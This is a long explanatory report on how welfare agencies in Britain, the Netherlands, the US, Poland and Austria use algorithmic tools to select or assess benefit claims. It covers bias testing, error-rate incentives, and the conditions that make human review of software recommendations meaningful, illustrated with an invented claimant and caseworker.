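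The July 2025 assessment uses two ratios to compare each group of claimants with a reference group. The first compares how often the model flagged claimants, and the second compares how often those flags were correct, meaning that staff declined the request.

| Group | Reference group | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
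| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model failed most clearly for people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were right little more than half as often. The flagging rate for people over 65 was 49 times that of the 35-to-44 group, but people over 65 made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

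DWP treats it as a good outcome when both ratios for a group lie on the same side of 1. This test is lenient. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, even though the model flagged them almost as often as single people and was right only about a quarter as often. Flags were right about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, which is some reassurance that the model wasn't flagging requests simply because of nationality. But because the model flagged non-UK nationals' requests much more often, it also wrongly flagged them more than twice as often.

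Leaving nationality out of the model wouldn't necessarily remove this gap. The IMA (2026), the public body that monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, made a visit and saw classified material, then accepted that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. If so, the difference has to come from other details of a claim that vary with nationality.

DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and that it could keep using the model, but it promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

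### The trial in Universal Credit reviews

The advances model was the only machine-learning model DWP used on a large scale in 2025, and the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four more in development or testing. In November 2026 the department confirmed that it was trialling a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Sarah Healey, its most senior official, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model underperformed. DWP will keep some of the criteria secret so that people can't game them.

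The Administrative Fairness Lab objected that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures support this for age and nationality. They suggest the opposite for people who reported an illness, although reporting an illness isn't the same as being legally disabled. The Lab also complained that only 21 percent of reviews find an error, so most people are reviewed unnecessarily. According to IBTimes UK, DWP replied that the reviews had prevented £1.7 billion in incorrect payments and repeated that staff would make the decisions. This addresses who decides, but the Lab was mainly asking who gets reviewed and what they are told about the reason.

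The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) shows that staff and contractors had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found 243,600 incorrect claims (21 percent), some of which were underpaid. More than 900,000 reviews found nothing wrong. The share of incorrect claims fell from 32 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the third, which the National Audit Office noted was lower than the department had expected.

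DWP wasn't yet using a model to select these reviews, so none of this is evidence against the new one. Andrew Western (2024), in *Universal Credit*, told Parliament in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select them. The 21 percent is better seen as a rough baseline for the model to exceed. DWP was already targeting the reviews by other means, so it isn't the rate that random selection would give.

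The 21 percent figure is also not comparable with the better-known figure for Universal Credit overpayments, which the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts at 8.5 percent for 2025–26. The overpayment figure is a share of money, while the 21 percent is a share of claims, so a claim that is £5 out counts in full towards the 21 percent but hardly affects the overpayment figure. A proper comparison is feasible because DWP already checks a statistical sample of Universal Credit claims every year to estimate overpayments. It could run the same checks on the model's picks and on a random group, and publish both results.

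Banks now do some of the selection. In October 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that it had ordered banks to identify accounts whose holders may have too much in savings or have spent too long abroad. DWP says a flag doesn't indicate wrongdoing and only lets it investigate further. For the account holder, that may well mean another request for documents.

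### Amsterdam and Rotterdam

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair selection model. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a detailed history of the project, Smart Check, in 2025. Caseworkers had been deciding which applications for social assistance to investigate, and the city wanted a better way to choose. Its developers used about 3,400 past investigations to train an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how much each input adds to a score. They gave it 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous claims, and left out nationality, gender and age.

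Even so, tests on past cases found that the model was biased, wrongly flagging applicants with a migrant background more often than others. DWP's model was later found to do much the same with foreign nationals. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model and others less. The gap shrank in further tests. The city's participation council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, still opposed the project.

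In 2023 Amsterdam ran the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was again biased, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was hardly any better at finding those that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

With only 1,600 applications, there were few wrong flags in any one group, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The pilot still shows that a model can pass a bias test on old cases and fail on new applicants. Amsterdam learned this from a limited trial that compared the model with the city's own caseworkers, and it was willing to stop the pilot.

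Rotterdam deployed its model with far weaker safeguards. From 2017 the city scored about 30,000 benefit recipients a year and investigated some of those with the highest scores. The model used more than 300 variables, including recipients' command of Dutch and caseworkers' remarks about their appearance. Rotterdam suspended it in 2021 after the city's audit office warned of bias. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and showed that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

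### What counts as an error in SNAP

American states have more reason than Amsterdam to keep using a disappointing tool, because the new federal law will charge them for high payment error rates. A state will pay 5 percent of its SNAP benefit costs if its error rate is 6 to 8 percent, 10 percent if it is 8 to 10 percent, and 15 percent above that. CBS News reported that only ten states were below 6 percent in 2025, and that the others could together owe about $9 billion.

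Because of these steps, a small drop in the error rate can save a state a lot of money. A state that pays out $1 billion a year in food assistance would save $50 million by cutting its rate from 8.1 to 7.9 percent. Software that costs $1 million or $4 million looks cheap by comparison, even if nobody knows whether it works.

The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. States Newsroom, citing the Brookings Institution, noted that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error. Federal reviewers check a sample of refusals and terminations, but they report the results as a separate rate that does not affect what a state pays. A caseworker who approves Denise's claim despite doubts about her pay slips therefore risks adding to the state's payment error rate, while refusing her over one missing pay slip cannot raise that rate, even if she was entitled to the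 money.

Because the rate includes underpayments, the rule also rewards a state for finding a household that gets $60 a month too little. The bias toward stinginess arises when the choice is between a small award and none. A state could correct for it by tracking how many flagged applicants it refuses and rechecking a sample of those refusals.

Britain's fraud and error statistics also leave out money that claimants miss out on because of their own mistakes, such as not telling DWP that a condition has worsened. The National Audit Office reports that this came to an estimated £3.7 billion in 2025–26, a figure DWP publishes separately. If DWP designs a model only to reduce the official total, it has no reason to make the model search for these claimants.

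Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that tools meant to support people tend to gradually become tools for policing them, because officials can count money saved and violations found within a budget year but can't easily report a crisis that never happened. He says it usually takes a court, a new law or a scandal to reverse this. His six American cases are too few to show how common the pattern is, but the SNAP rules fit it well.

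### Michigan and Florida

Michigan hopes its case reader will lower its error rate, which was nearly 10 percent. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that staff could manually review only a small number of cases. The tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, would let the department scan every case before payment and focus on those most likely to contain errors. A spokeswoman said that eligibility staff remained responsible for all decisions.

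What counts as "most likely" is a policy choice. Knezek said that households of one or two people account for the largest number of errors, while bigger households account for the largest errors in dollars. Because the federal error rate is a share of dollars, a state that wants to lower it has a reason to direct more of its checks to large families. He also said that the tool helps target the cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are honest mistakes. A caseworker who takes a flag as a sign of fraud may treat the applicant differently from one who expects a typing error.

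According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, Knezek reported 17,500 case reads in three months. He said that in about 1,500 reads the tool had caught more than $150,000 of potential payment errors, an average of roughly $100 per read. These figures don't include how many of the potential errors caseworkers confirmed, how many were underpayments or how many errors the tool missed. Michigan hasn't published an evaluation that reports these counts or compares the cases the tool selects with random ones.

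The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the department for its records. Its attorney Phil Mayer wants evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English, and proof that the state got federal approval for it. He said the state has an incentive to deny benefits wrongly. Adding to the suspicion, Michigan has falsely accused thousands of people of fraud through its unemployment system, MiDAS.

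Before-and-after comparisons of error rates are easy to misread. In Florida, AI software meant to reduce errors can't have caused the rise recorded through May 2026, because the state didn't sign its contract with the vendor, Executive Information Solutions, until 11 September 2026. The state's official SNAP error rate was 12.97 percent in 2025, and its preliminary average for 2026 was 14.49 percent through March, 14.52 percent through April and 14.61 percent through May. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* suggested that the legislature's $4 million effort to reduce errors with AI had increased them.

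The same caution should apply if Florida's rate falls. The number of Floridians on SNAP dropped by 22 percent in the year to July 2026, which may have changed the mix of cases. After a court ruling, the federal government is also letting states recalculate their rates to give them more time to adapt to the new law. Either change could lower the rate even if the software had no effect. Florida might not welcome a slightly lower rate. If its final rate for 2026 stays above 13.3 percent, it won't have to share benefit costs until fiscal year 2030, whereas a rate of 13 percent could cost it up to $1 billion.

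### The case for checking before payment

Tools like Michigan's could do real good, because agencies make many mistakes themselves and claimants often suffer for them. The National Audit Office puts underpayments caused by official error in Britain at £1.2 billion in 2025–26. DWP also overpaid an estimated £62 million because it did not account for people's income from other benefits, even though its own records generally show those benefits. Software could find such mismatches without asking claimants for documents. MPs complained in the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* that DWP's work on the causes of error had concentrated on claimants and neglected officials.

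It also matters whether staff check a claim before or after the first payment. If someone types 38 hours instead of 12 into Denise's file, a check before that payment could spare her months of reduced food assistance. If the entry understates her hours, the check could spare her a debt, because SNAP recipients must repay overpayments, which states usually deduct from later benefits. Conventional quality control examines a sample of cases after payment, so it can measure these errors but can't prevent most of them. Staff have time to read only a few files in full before payment, so even a mediocre tool could help them choose which ones.

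Selection models can also be used to find people who need help. DWP uses one to identify child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports DWP's own estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. One advantage of this use is that wrongly flagging a case does little harm, because the result is an unnecessary phone call to a parent.

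Dedyaev proposes judging all such systems by who bears the burden of a false flag. By that test, the same case reader could help or harm Denise, depending on office routine. If her caseworker opens the file, sees that the pay slips explain the discrepancy and clears the flag, the agency loses a few minutes. If the caseworker holds the application and writes to her for another month of pay slips, the burden falls on Denise, who may lose the benefit if the letter goes to an old address. Michigan's figures don't distinguish between these outcomes.

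## What a caseworker needs in order to review a recommendation

Whether Denise's caseworker clears a mistaken flag or leaves Denise to deal with it depends largely on what information the caseworker can see, whom she can ask and how much time she has to review it.

Some years ago, Denise received Social Security disability benefits during a long illness. Social Security has now found that it underpaid her and sends her the missing $900. She uploads a bank statement showing the deposit with her periodic report. The document-reading software picks out the $900, enters it as monthly income because Social Security normally pays people every month, and recommends a lower benefit.

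SNAP cuts the monthly benefit by roughly 30 cents for each extra dollar of income after deductions, so Denise's benefit would fall from $460 to $190. Housing costs can make the drop bigger, but this example leaves them out. Over six months she would lose $1,620, which is more than the back payment. Under federal rules, a one-off Social Security back payment doesn't count as income, although it can count towards the savings limit in states that apply one.

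### A proper review

Ruth, Denise's caseworker and another invented character, opens the file before she sees the recommendation. She must first enter her own estimate of Denise's income, which she puts at about $1,600 a month based on the pay slips. The system then shows her the software's figure of $2,500, the $900 that accounts for the difference, and a link to the bank statement line where the $900 appears.

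The statement covers three months and shows one payment from Social Security. This could be a one-time payment or the first of a new monthly benefit, so Ruth searches Social Security's records, which state agencies can consult electronically, and finds no current benefit. She then calls Denise, who reads out the letter that came with the money and sends a photo of it.

Ruth changes the $900 from monthly income to a one-off payment, has the rules engine recalculate, and checks the savings limit. If she only typed $460 over the recommended $190, the wrong entry would stay in the file and the software would probably make the same recommendation next time. In her note, she records the date of the call, the contents of the letter, the rule on back payments, and her reason for departing from the recommendation. She sends a copy to the team that runs the software, because other claimants with back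 payments may have the same problem.

As an illustration, all this might take 25 minutes: five for the file, three for the search, ten for the call, and seven for the correction and the note. If Denise is with a client when the phone rings, the review will run into the next day, and Ruth must be able to leave the payment unchanged until then.

### The same claim with a rubber stamp

In another office, Denise's file opens with a red banner showing an income change, a new benefit of $190 and a confidence score of 94 percent. The bank statement is in a separate system with its own login. Ruth can accept the recommendation with one click, but to disagree she has to fill in a form that goes to her supervisor, and the monthly report on her work counts these forms. She has 40 more files to finish that day. Social Security did pay Denise $900, so the recommendation looks plausible, and Ruth accepts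 it in under a minute.

The file now records that a caseworker reviewed and approved the change. In both offices, Ruth satisfies the merit-staff rule, has the formal power to refuse, and is equally conscientious. Telling her to be more diligent would not have put the bank statement on her screen.

### Two attempts to write the conditions down

In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on "meaningful human intervention", its term for involvement that keeps a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final text has four parts:

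- People: reviewers consider all relevant factors, including some that the software didn't use, and know enough about AI to judge its output.
- Technology and design: the interface is clear, puts data in context and discourages automation bias.
- Process: the review happens at the right point, with a manageable workload and real authority to override.
- Governance: the organisation has a written policy, trains its staff and monitors the results, including how often staff override.

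The March consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), has the same four parts and works through them with examples and questions for the people who design a review. The authority presents it as a tool rather than a checklist, since some questions won't fit every process. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) notes that the guidance doesn't settle what counts as a "decision" or when one affects somebody significantly.

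The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is largely a list of mistaken assumptions. Organisations assume that software will hand unusual cases to a person, that its output doesn't influence whoever checks it, that this person knows what to do and has the authority and means to disagree, and that people and machines do better together than either does alone. For its requirements, the paper relies on Sterz and colleagues (2024), who say a reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to prevent harm to the people affected.

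Denise's claim suggests a slightly longer list, because "relevant information" covers several things, any of which can be missing on its own. To review the recommendation, Ruth needed evidence the software hadn't used, a way to reach Denise, the reason for the recommendation, knowledge of both the benefit rules and the tool, enough time, and authority she could use without being penalized.

### Evidence beyond the software's

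If Ruth can see only the data the software used, she can check its arithmetic but cannot discover that it misread the payment. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats this as a legal problem too, because a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to consider further information. In its draft's examples, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like a sign of fraud, and an address field is empty because the authorities are keeping someone's address secret for her protection. Software can easily treat either as suspicious, but a person who looks or asks will soon find the explanation.

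Software could do some of this work. EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that detects when income records conflict with what the claimant declared and transfers the case to a member of staff. A rule like that would have caught Denise's payment, because she had declared no Social Security income. But EDPS warns that a system won't do this unless someone builds it in, and even then it catches only the conflicts its designers thought of.

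Often only the claimant has the missing fact. Denise's letter was in a kitchen drawer, where Ruth could not have found it. But contacting the claimant can also do harm. The Dutch draft notes that a request for more information may be unwelcome and can itself have a significant effect on the person. Reading out one letter over the phone takes Denise ten minutes, while answering a standard demand for three months of statements takes her far longer and may not even produce the letter, because she still wouldn't know what the problem is.

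Reviewers may not notice that information is missing. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), respondents to the Dutch consultation raised people's tendency to judge from what they can see and forget the rest, which psychologists call "what you see is all there is". A tidy summary screen probably makes this worse. Showing reviewers everything would not solve the problem, because hundreds of data points would overwhelm them and some, such as nationality, would invite prejudice.

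### Reasons, and the Dutch childcare scandal

Ruth found the error quickly because the screen showed her which $900 to look at. Otherwise she would have had to recheck all of Denise's income, and she wouldn't have done that with 40 files waiting in the office.

From 2013 the Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefit, used a model to score applications for risk and sent high-scoring ones to staff. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that those staff got no information about why the model had given a high score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and a reviewer who knew that might have discounted the score or complained about the model. Someone told only that a parent is "high risk" will often find some fault, perhaps a missing signature or an unpaid share of the nursery's fees, because the benefit involves so much paperwork.

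For years the tax office reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors like these. This harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of them from migrant families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Reasons on the screen wouldn't have prevented most of this. Many of the best-known cases began with investigations of entire childminding agencies, and staff would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule on repayment. But reasons would have let the people handling the files see that nationality was affecting who got checked. As recently as August 2025, the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax office to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against Article 22 and other rules (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

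Studies from outside benefits work show that explanations can mislead as well as help. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians chose significantly less well when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation. EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple, and Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can increase overreliance.

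These findings seem less contradictory if what matters is whether the reviewer can check the explanation. "Social Security income, $900 a month" is reassuring, but it only restates the error. Ruth can check it by following the link to the bank statement. A rules engine can usually supply such a link for each figure, but a model that combines hundreds of variables often can't. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation argued that meaningful review of such a model is impossible. The March draft is more cautious. It says that meaningful review is generally feasible for rule-based systems and leaves open whether new techniques will provide enough insight into the others.

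### Competence, and a British matching tool

Ruth knew the rule on back payments from her ordinary training. It would also help her to know that the software tends to mistake single payments for regular ones, which she won't learn from a benefits manual. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that reviewers should know the tool's main inputs, how often it makes mistakes and which groups it flags more often. It also asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the tool. Where one person can't master both the benefit and the software, its draft recommends a team that includes someone who understands the benefit and someone who understands the software.

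The EDPS wants training to include real examples of the system's failures, because seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. Training also goes out of date, since staff may have learned to watch for errors that the system no longer makes. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, therefore asks them to re-examine their oversight arrangements whenever they update a system.

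The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies on training to keep staff alert to errors made by a tool used for Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits the work they can do. Applicants describe their medical conditions in their own words. According to DWP's official record, *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, software matches each description to the department's list of recognised conditions, and a member of staff validates the match. The task is narrow but easy to get wrong, since an applicant who writes "trouble with my nerves" could mean anxiety or nerve damage.

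In its risk assessment, the department considers whether the tool might make the staff member's decision less meaningful. Its answer, quoted by The Independent, is that staff have been trained to make sure they check the result and "do not simply accept" it. The department is right to record the risk. But training can only make staff competent to check. It doesn't give them time to telephone an applicant about an ambiguous phrase, and telling them to check doesn't show that they do.

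The best available evidence comes from a critic, Big Brother Watch, whose *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025) says that the first version of the tool, in use from 2020 to 2024, found the right match only 35 percent of the time and that staff had to correct the other 65 percent. (The group also says that the tool determines eligibility, which goes further than the official record.) Although the software performed badly by these figures, they are rather encouraging about the staff, who must have been checking the matches to correct so many. If the figures come from staff corrections, however, any wrong match that staff accepted would count as right, and the tool's true accuracy would be below 35 percent.

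A more accurate version would be harder to supervise. Staff know they have to check when two matches in three need correcting, but they may stop checking if only one in 50 does. EDPS notes that vigilance declines when errors are rare. This is no reason to keep a bad tool, and EDPS's checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly shouldn't go into use until its makers have fixed it. Although EDPS has no authority over a British department, and a wrong match that staff catch wastes only a little time, the first version was not fit to run for four years by that standard.

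### Time and authority

The Dutch authority sets no minimum number of minutes for a review, because the right amount depends on the decision. It recommends testing the process with reviewers before launch to see how long they need, and it is wary of daily targets for the number of files to finish, which put pressure on the review. The EDPS would cap each reviewer's workload per shift, which protects the review.

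Even a time target that looks generous can cut short the reviews that matter most. Suppose nine recommendations in ten take Ruth four minutes each to check and the tenth takes 25. The average is 6.1 minutes, so a manager might reasonably allow six. On a day when two files in ten need the longer check, the average rises to 8.2 minutes, and the quickest way for Ruth to get back to six is to stop telephoning people.

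Caseworkers can also have formal authority to change a recommendation but be discouraged from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drawing on research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022), reports that the advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff in the pilot not to correct categories because "the Ministry will check it". According to EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to intervene.

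The Polish ministry didn't need to punish anybody to get this result. If employees are questioned only when they disagree with the software, a sensible employee with a full caseload will agree whenever she is unsure. The Dutch draft says that employers should check reviewers' work without making them suffer for honest mistakes, but also that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the software. How the agency uses its records probably matters most, because Ruth will write more frankly if her notes lead to repairs than if they may come up in her appraisal.

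The EDPS checklist suggests that job descriptions state explicitly that staff may override the software, and that staff have a formal way to halt the whole system, without reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. If Ruth could halt the system, she could report the problem with back payments and also have the agency hold every similar reduction until someone had examined the software.

Reviewers' aims also affect their decisions, and employers influence those aims. EDPS describes research by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), who ran experiments on biased software recommendations with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Reviewers were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A state facing federal charges for its payment error rate also has a financial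 interest, and its caseworkers will be aware of it.

### What the screen does to a reviewer's judgement

None of the experiments that follow took place in a benefit office. They are still the best available guide to choosing an interface, but an agency that adopts one of these designs should test it with its own staff.

The screen in the first office did not show the recommendation until Ruth had made her own estimate. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first figure people see pulls their later judgement towards it. Anchoring may partly explain why expertise gives limited protection against bad advice. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, described by EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage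 doctors to form a first opinion before seeing the software's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs of this kind on online volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design made people answer before they saw the software's suggestion. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. Caseworkers may well dislike such designs too.

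Estimating in advance also works only for figures the reviewer can work out independently. Ruth can add up pay slips, but nobody can read an application and come up with a fraud score of 0.7. For risk scores, it makes more sense to let her read the file and note any concerns before the score appears.

The order and appearance of information can also bias a review. The Dutch draft warns that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none, and it cites Green and Chen (2021), who found that people were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score. If staff work down an alphabetical list of towns and run out of time, people in Amsterdam will get more checks than people in Zoetermeer. For Denise's claim, a neutral line such as "one payment from Social Security, $900" would be better than "undeclared income", which is wrong under the federal rules and makes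 her sound dishonest.

Regulators tend to favour showing confidence scores. The EDPS includes them in its checklist, and they could help Ruth decide which recommendations to check more closely. But if 94 of every 100 Social Security deposits are monthly benefits, the software would be right to report 94 percent confidence for all of them, and the six people who had received one-off payments would still lose money. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked volunteers to guess people's income levels with help from a model. Confidence scores helped the volunteers learn when to trust the model but did not make their final answers more accurate. The researchers suggested that better decisions may also require people to know things the model doesn't. Ruth would find it more useful to have a note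 that the most common error with such deposits is mistaking a back payment for a monthly one.

Finally, an agency has to decide when Ruth must give reasons for her decisions. Many systems ask for a reason only when staff override a recommendation, and the British regulator's advice to log every override with reasons could easily lead to the same design. That design produces a useful record, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding, as in Poland. Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should be able to justify accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting it. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some support for this approach. In simulated flight tasks, students who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of overreliance on an automated aid.

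The experiment didn't test a compulsory text box. A busy caseworker who has to fill one in for every file will soon start pasting "agree with recommendation". A specific question, such as which document shows that the payment is monthly, is harder to answer without checking the file. An agency could limit such questions to recommendations that would reduce or stop someone's benefit.

Some respondents to the Dutch consultation went further and proposed that software shouldn't present the reviewer with a finished decision at all. In Denise's case, the system could find the deposit and prompt Ruth to establish whether it was monthly or one-off before calculating anything. Ruth knows how to investigate that question, and she wouldn't have to challenge a recommended $190. This design suits claims that depend on a few identifiable facts, but it wouldn't help with a risk score, where no single fact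 determines the result.

### Who answers for a bad review

If Denise's benefit is wrongly cut, the log will show Ruth's name but not the names of the people who put the bank statement in another system, set the six-minute target or decided that disagreements go to the supervisor. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned that mistakes often follow from broader choices like these, and that a reviewer's involvement can give a system legitimacy while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They suggested that large organisations make a named senior person responsible for the whole process and train managers as well as reviewers.

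EDPS compares this with aviation, where a verdict of pilot error can hide poor training or a badly designed cockpit. It recommends that an organisation look for the causes of a failure before blaming the operator. For Denise's claim, that means asking why the software treated the $900 as monthly, why Ruth had no reason to doubt it, and how many other claimants have received a back payment since the agency started using the software.

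## How caseworkers respond to recommendations in practice

Ruth can get a case wrong even when she has the bank statement and time to call Denise. She can accept a bad recommendation or overturn a good one. Human review reduces errors only if caseworkers overturn more bad recommendations than good ones.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a share *e* of recommendations is wrong. Caseworkers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn a share *f* of the right ones. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

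$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

The first term is the wrong recommendations that caseworkers let through. The second is the right ones they overturn.

If 5 percent of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and caseworkers catch 40 percent of those errors, the net effect on accuracy depends on how many of the 9,500 correct recommendations they overturn.

| | They overturn 3% of right recommendations | They overturn 1% of right recommendations |
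|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 200 | 200 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 285 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 585 (5.85%) | 395 (3.95%) |
| All overrides | 485 (4.85%) | 295 (2.95%) |
| Share of overrides that were right | 41% | 68% |

Without any review, 5 percent of the decisions would have been wrong, so the first group of caseworkers raised the error rate. They also overrode the software more often. An override rate, whether high or near zero, is therefore not a reliable sign of how carefully caseworkers review decisions.

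For simple yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. An agency can't tell from an ordinary log whether they are, but it can find out by planting test cases with known answers. More accurate software makes this threshold harder to meet. If 1 percent of recommendations were wrong and caseworkers caught 40 percent of those, they would have to overturn fewer than about 0.4 percent of the right ones for review to reduce the total number of errors.

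The formula also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose that, in the better group, all 200 corrections stop overpayments and all 95 mistakes deny food assistance to eligible families who would otherwise have received it. The error rate falls to 3.95 percent, but the review does more harm than good if a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as an overpayment. That seems likely for food assistance, because an overpayment of $50 costs the state $50 or leaves the household with a $50 debt, while a refused family may go short of food for months. An agency should therefore estimate *c* and *f* separately for recommendations that favour the claimant and those that don't.

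### Job centres in Poland and Austria

The Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups shows how little we can learn from an override rate alone. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs how the system worked from ministry documents and interviews. The software needed answers to 24 questions. It took eight, such as age and education, from existing records, and a caseworker entered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points. The software combined the points into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to enter it, and recommended a group, or profile.

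People in profile I got job placement and a few other services. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, and those in profile III no longer had to look for work but could get almost no help. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that 2 percent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. Someone given the wrong profile could therefore miss out on a training course or a subsidised job.

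Caseworkers in Poland changed fewer than 4 percent of the software's profiles of unemployed people. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives an early figure of just under 1 percent. It is unlikely that the software was right nearly every time. The law required job centres to give people help that suited their needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula to produce groups of a chosen size, first aiming for a 20–60–20 split and later for 15–70–15. The ministry estimated that the second adjustment would affect the classification of more than 10 percent of unemployed people, even though their needs hadn't changed. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work.

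The official rate also misses disagreements that caseworkers kept to themselves. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly. Openly changing a profile required a written justification, and some caseworkers quietly worked around the algorithm, for example by adjusting the answers to its questionnaire. The questionnaire accepted only one main reason for registering as unemployed, so a caseworker had some choice about which to enter when a person had several. If her choice produced the profile she thought right, the log recorded that she agreed with the software.

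Practice varied between offices. According to HIIG, many caseworkers treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Adjusting the profile could be good service or favouritism, and the override rate doesn't show which.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) sorts the influences on caseworkers' oversight into four groups: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had concentrated on automation bias, the mental shortcuts that lead people to rely too much on software. The Polish job centres offer examples of influences beyond these shortcuts. The ministry called the tool advisory but also wanted more uniform decisions (policy). Some managers discouraged overrides, and caseworkers had little time to consider them (organisation). A caseworker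 who sees assessing people as her job has more reason to question a score than one who thinks her job is to fill in the questionnaire (professionalism). The system prompted caseworkers for reasons only when they disagreed with it (technology). Training in automation bias wouldn't have removed most of these obstacles.

Other frontline staff describe a more balanced approach. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public employees about how they used algorithmic tools and found that they most often combined the output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the second most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews are useful for learning how people reason about a tool, but less reliable for measuring how often they defer to it, because few professionals like to say that they just accept its output.

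The Austrian employment-service system that later reached the Supreme Administrative Court nearly became a second large case. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) explains that the system would place people in the lowest group if they had less than a 25 percent chance of working for six months in the next two years. The published model lowered women's scores, and lowered them further for women with caring responsibilities. Advisers were supposed to correct unsuitable classifications, but the service also wanted the system to make advising more efficient, which left less time for long discussions about a score.

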